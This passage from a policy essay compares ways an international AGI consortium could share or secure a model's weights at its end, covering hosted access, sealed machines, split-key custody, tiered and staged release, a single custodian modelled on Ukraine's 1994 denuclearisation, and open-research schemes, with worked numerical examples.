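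Hosted access can make up for a member's shortage of chips, while a copy of the model can't. If the host guarantees every member the same amount of computing time, a member with no data centre can use the model as much as one with a hundred. The guarantee depends on the host keeping its promise, unless the servers are in several countries.

Privacy is harder to guarantee. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let governments monitor most of the data centres that run AI. According to a critique of the plan, at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide would run under a full promise not to keep users' requests. A defence ministry would be unlikely to send its plans to a monitored server without that promise.

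### Sealed machines

A member could instead keep the model at home in a form that it can use but not read. Urenco supplies centrifuges to foreign enrichment plants on similar terms. The operators can run the centrifuges without learning how to make them, a precaution against another theft like Khan's. Belfield gives two military examples of states relying on foreign equipment: British submarines carry American Trident missiles, and a French aircraft carrier launches its planes with an American catapult.

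The AI equivalent would be a server that decrypts the weights only inside its chips. If the server could run indefinitely, the supplier could not cut the owner off. If it needed a new licence every 90 days, the supplier could refuse to renew it, but the owner would have up to 90 days to negotiate or find a substitute. A longer licence would protect the owner better but make misuse harder to stop.

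A state that owned a sealed machine could spend years trying to open it in its best laboratories, and a single success would release the weights for good. The state could also train its own model on the sealed model's answers. Belfield notes that it takes time to develop security features for chips that don't make them much slower or more expensive, so a consortium that wanted sealed machines at the sunset would have to start designing them early.

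### A lock that needs six keys

In MacAskill's design, each of the nine founders holds an encrypted part of the weights and, "if technically feasible", at least six must agree before anyone can decrypt them.

One way to build such a lock is to encrypt the file and split the key. Suppose any two of three members should be able to recover the key. The project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each member one point on the line. Any two members can use their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A lock that needs six of nine members uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

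Splitting the key makes theft from storage much harder. If each founder independently has a 2% chance each year of having what it holds stolen, nine full copies give a 17% chance of at least one theft a year. With the split key, a thief needs six points, and the chance of six being stolen in the same year is about one in 200 million. In practice the risk would be higher, because the founders might share a security flaw and a thief could collect points over many years.

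The founders have to decrypt a locked model to run it, and a government that seizes the building while the model is running may get all of it. MacAskill wants the lock partly to prevent the United States from taking full control after the project creates AGI, but half of the project's computers would be there. The lock would be more useful on chips that also need the founders' approval to start. Belfield describes a version of this for training runs, in which the chips start only when every party has given cryptographic approval, and compares it to giving each party a veto.

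The encryption also follows a different rule from the vote. Under Forethought's draft, the other founders can't outvote the United States on releasing the weights, but they hold eight of the nine parts, and any six of them could decrypt the model without US agreement. The United States would probably notice this before signing and ask for a part that decryption always requires.

If the consortium ends and six founders can't agree, the model stays locked and nobody gets a copy. The leading member loses its advantage in finished models but keeps its researchers and chips, so it would probably be the first to build a replacement.

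### More for some members, or sooner for all

A consortium could also give some members more than others. In MacAskill's plan, the founders each hold part of the weights. Other states in good standing get cheap but restricted access over the internet, a share of the profits, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Belfield's example is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35. Its partners belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. The United States gets access first and benefits most.

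Tiers keep the number of full copies small and let a leader share with allies but not with rivals. However, top-tier members can still race each other, and lower-tier members have more reason to prepare in secret because they know from the treaty that they will be behind. This could be a serious problem with China, which MacAskill would invite to join but not as a founder.

There is probably a limit to how little the lowest tier can receive. The foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it also provides access. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that some licences could depend on what each member contributes. They also expect a group of states with different interests to find it harder to withhold technology than a single state would.

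Alternatively, every member could receive the same models and know-how in stages. Under AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a model's developer would have a period of exclusivity, followed by an outside audit. Depending on the result, the model would become open-source or pass to a national body or an international consortium that can operate it safely. An AGI consortium could use a similar audit to decide whether its members were ready for the weights or should keep using a hosted version.

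Members could use a hosted version of the model for defense before they receive the weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The point is reasonable, though Nvidia has an interest in it because it sells the chips that open models run on. Suppose banks, hospitals and power companies need nine months to repair the flaws that the final model can find, and a thief gets a copy of the weights six months after the members do. If repairs begin when the members receive the weights, attackers have three months to exploit the remaining flaws. If members can use the hosted version to scan their own systems six months earlier, the repairs finish three months before the theft.

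Staging disadvantages everyone except the leader. Whoever holds the full model is ahead between stages, and each stage is another opportunity to find that the others aren't ready.

### One custodian and the Soviet warheads

The members could also let one state keep the model and compensate the rest. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving nuclear warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 1992, only Russia among the four was to remain a nuclear power.

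Ukraine took longest to persuade. Brookings (2016) describes what Ukraine wanted settled before it gave up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It wanted to know what would protect its territory without the weapons, which seemed to offer some security. The warheads also contained highly enriched uranium, which was worth money because it could be diluted into reactor fuel. In Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*, officials put Ukraine's share of the processed uranium at about $1 billion, out of $12 billion for all four states.

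The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents reached a deal in January 1994. According to *Prospects for Ukrainian denuclearization after the Moscow trilateral statement*, it committed Ukraine "again" to comply with the Lisbon Protocol, which suggests that the original promise had settled little. Under the annex to the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months, and in exchange Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. Ukrainian monitors would watch Russia dismantle the warheads, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million.

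The presidents agreed that the warheads and the fuel should move at the same time (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994), so neither side had to trust the other for long. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* reports that this part went fairly smoothly.

Ukraine was to receive security promises only after it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. They came in the Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine signed with the United States, Britain and Russia in December 1994. Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* describes it as an exchange of Ukraine's weapons for guarantees of its sovereignty and territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and according to Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025), the other signatories did too little to stop it.

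The lesson for a consortium is to prefer compensation that members receive as they give something up. Chips are the nearest equivalent to the reactor fuel Ukraine received for its warheads, since a state can keep using them after relations go bad. A promise not to use the model against other members resembles Russia's assurances to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum, and a state with sole control of an AGI would be harder to hold to its word than Russia was.

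The custodian would also have to receive the only copy of the weights. Inspectors can't count hidden copies the way they could count Ukraine's warheads as they left, so the arrangement has to begin before any member receives the weights. At that point, the other members have little to offer in exchange except their consent or, under split custody, their parts of the key.

Shares in a company are another form of compensation. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies with shareholders from many countries develop AGI. Each company's host government could still regulate it or stop its work, but legal and structural devices would discourage any government from seizing it. Foreign shareholders would profit from the AGI, but the host government could still decide how to use it, and the devices might do little to stop a government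 that thought its survival was at stake. Bostrom says that he is not highly confident in the model and offers it for comparison with other options.

### Open research with secured weights

Plan A would make the know-how public but not the model weights. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said its first two principles are buying time and "total research transparency". Nearly all AI research would be public, including algorithms, code and documentation. Anyone could pay to run experiments on unfinished versions of the leading models, with the same access as a company's own researchers. Planned Obsolescence notes in a footnote that even the company's researchers could not see the weights.

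The system would use two kinds of data centre. One runs approved models for customers and releases only their answers. The other trains new models and keeps two sets of records. The weights, some of the data and a few training settings go into a database that nobody can read directly. Everything else goes into an open database, and whatever anyone requests from it becomes public. American and Chinese monitors would check that the companies keep the records properly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

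A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data helps to keep the weights inside. If a model's file is ten terabytes, smuggling it out would take

10^13 ÷ 10^6 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. A thief who could disguise only 1% of the traffic would need about 32 years. Since a copy of everything that leaves also goes onto a public record, a thief who used much more than that would probably attract attention.

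Plan A also describes three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers stay inside a secure area with auditors from both countries. Only three things can leave: reports that both sides have approved, weights bound for the data centres that serve customers, and the researchers themselves, who will remember much of what they saw. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and can't leave or communicate with anyone outside, so the public has to rely on the auditors. The third is a halt to large-scale AI research, which inspectors could enforce by checking chips and buildings without seeing any code.

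The team prefers total transparency because it fears badly designed regulation more than secret projects, and because outside experts could spot mistakes in research they could read. It also expects that transparency would lead companies to put less effort into risky methods. For example, a company that found a way for its models to reason in a form people can't follow would gain little by pursuing it if every competitor received the method immediately.

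That argument is weaker when compute is unequal. A developer with five times as many chips can apply a published idea sooner and on a larger scale, so it still has a reason to look for new ideas. Total transparency also helps secret projects, and the published methods might make openly available models more dangerous.

For a consortium with an end date, the attraction is that most know-how reaches members as they produce it. Suppose research adds one unit of know-how a month for *T* months, a fraction *f* of it can spread through open records, and members see each result after *d* months. What remains to hand over at the end is

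(1 − f) × T + f × d.

The Plan A team very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. If the consortium lasted ten years and leaks were delayed by one month, about 40, 64 and 103 of the 120 units, respectively, would remain to be shared on the last day. These guesses are for leaks to outsiders, so members with their own auditors and researchers on site might learn more.

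Large training datasets make up much of what does not spread, and members can copy these as files at the end. Ideas and methods make up most of what spreads early, and members who use them for years gain skill that no last-day transfer could give them. The leader would also not give up its whole advantage in know-how on a single date. An AGI consortium could limit the openness to its members, but it would then lose much of the outside criticism that the Plan A team values.

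Even with total transparency, someone would have to own the weights when the consortium ends, so a separate arrangement is needed for them. Each member could receive a full copy, hosted access or part of a key.

### The arrangements compared

The table shows how each arrangement does on four tests, with separate entries for whether the leader and the weakest member would sign. The entries are inferences from each arrangement's terms. Those for the four research rules are also based on the assumption that the weights stay locked.

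| Arrangement | Does it remove a lead at the sunset? | Does it limit proliferation? | Does it allow for unequal compute? | Would the leader sign? | Would the weakest member sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies and know-how for all | Yes, except for private additions | No | No | Only early or for a high price | Yes |
| Split custody | In finished models only | Yes, until someone unlocks them | No | Perhaps, with a veto | Probably |
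| Hosted access | Only if the host has no privileges | Yes | Yes, with guaranteed time | Yes, as host | Only without a better offer |
| Sealed machines | Mostly, for the final model | Yes, until someone opens one | Only if members also share out the machines | Probably | Probably, with long licences |
| Tiers | Only within the top tier | Partly | No | Yes | Only if the lowest tier gets reliable access |
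| Staged release | Yes, but late | It delays it | No | More readily than a single handover | Yes, with firm dates |
| Single custodian | No | Yes | No, though it can pay others in chips | Yes, as custodian | Only if paid in advance |
| Total research transparency | Mostly, in know-how | For weights, not for methods | No | Reluctantly | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Partly | Better for methods | No | More readily | Yes, if it has its own auditors |
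| Algorithmic security | Very little | Yes | No | Yes, if its own staff are inside | Probably not |
| Halt to large-scale research | No, it preserves the lead | Yes | Partly, since extra chips can't buy new models | Only if it fears an accident | Perhaps, if it can use existing models |

None of these arrangements passes every test. Those that limit proliferation generally leave one party in control of something the others need. Only hosted access deals directly with the shortage of chips, but it depends most on the host's good behaviour.

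### Three members with 75, 15 and 5 units of compute

Suppose a consortium has a large member with 75 units of compute, a middle member with 15 and a small member with 5. The next table shows how many units each could use to run the final model, and what the small member would have left if the large one stopped cooperating.

| Arrangement | Large | Middle | Small | Small, if the large member withdraws |
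|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies for all | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Sealed machines licensed by the large member | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 until the licence expires, then 0 |
| The large member hosts six units for each of the others | 63 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Copies for the large and middle members, which host six and three units for the small one | 69 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| The large member as sole custodian | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

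The middle member would do much better with its own copy than with six hosted units. The small member would do slightly better with the hosted units, as long as the host kept its promise. Suppose a complete cut-off would do the small member damage worth 15 units, because its hospitals and government offices relied on the model. It should accept a single host only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below about 5%.

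Having two independent hosts would help the small member a lot. With nine units from them, it would come out ahead even if each host had a 29% chance per year of cutting it off. If the hosts were close allies that always acted together, the highest yearly risk it could accept would fall to about 17%.

Split custody gives the small member more influence than its compute alone would. If any two of the three members can unlock the model, the large member needs only one partner, so the other two may compete to offer it a lower price. Those two could also unlock the model without the large member. If all three had to agree, nobody could be left out, but the member with 5 units could block the member with 75.

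The best choice for this consortium is probably to open the research to all three members while the consortium lasts, then give full copies to the large and middle members and have both host the model for the small one. The middle member has enough chips to restrain the large one, and the small member gets more use of the model than it would from its own copy. The large member gives up six units and sole possession of the model. It might accept that if the middle member were an ally, but if the middle member were its main rival, the large member would probably insist on hosting, and the rival would probably refuse.

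The choice also depends on how soon someone builds a better model than the consortium's final one. Suppose the large member needs three months to train such a successor. With the same recipe and no new chips, the middle member would need 15 months and the small one 45 months. If everyone's compute doubled every six months, they would need about 10 and 17 months. If a successor is likely soon, a right to use later models is worth more to the small member than a copy of the present one. If the members pause development, a copy stays valuable for longer, both to them and to anyone who steals it.

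Sealed machines would be better than copies if they could withstand a determined state, because they give members the same use of the model with less risk of theft. If they can't, members have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of domination by the large member. If each holder has a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 9.6% with one holder, 18.3% with two and 26.1% with three. If one theft in five leads to a disaster as bad as domination, the second copy has to reduce the chance of domination by about 1.7 percentage points to be worth the risk, and the third by about 1.6. A copy held by a state with 15 units could plausibly do that, but this is less plausible for a state with 5.
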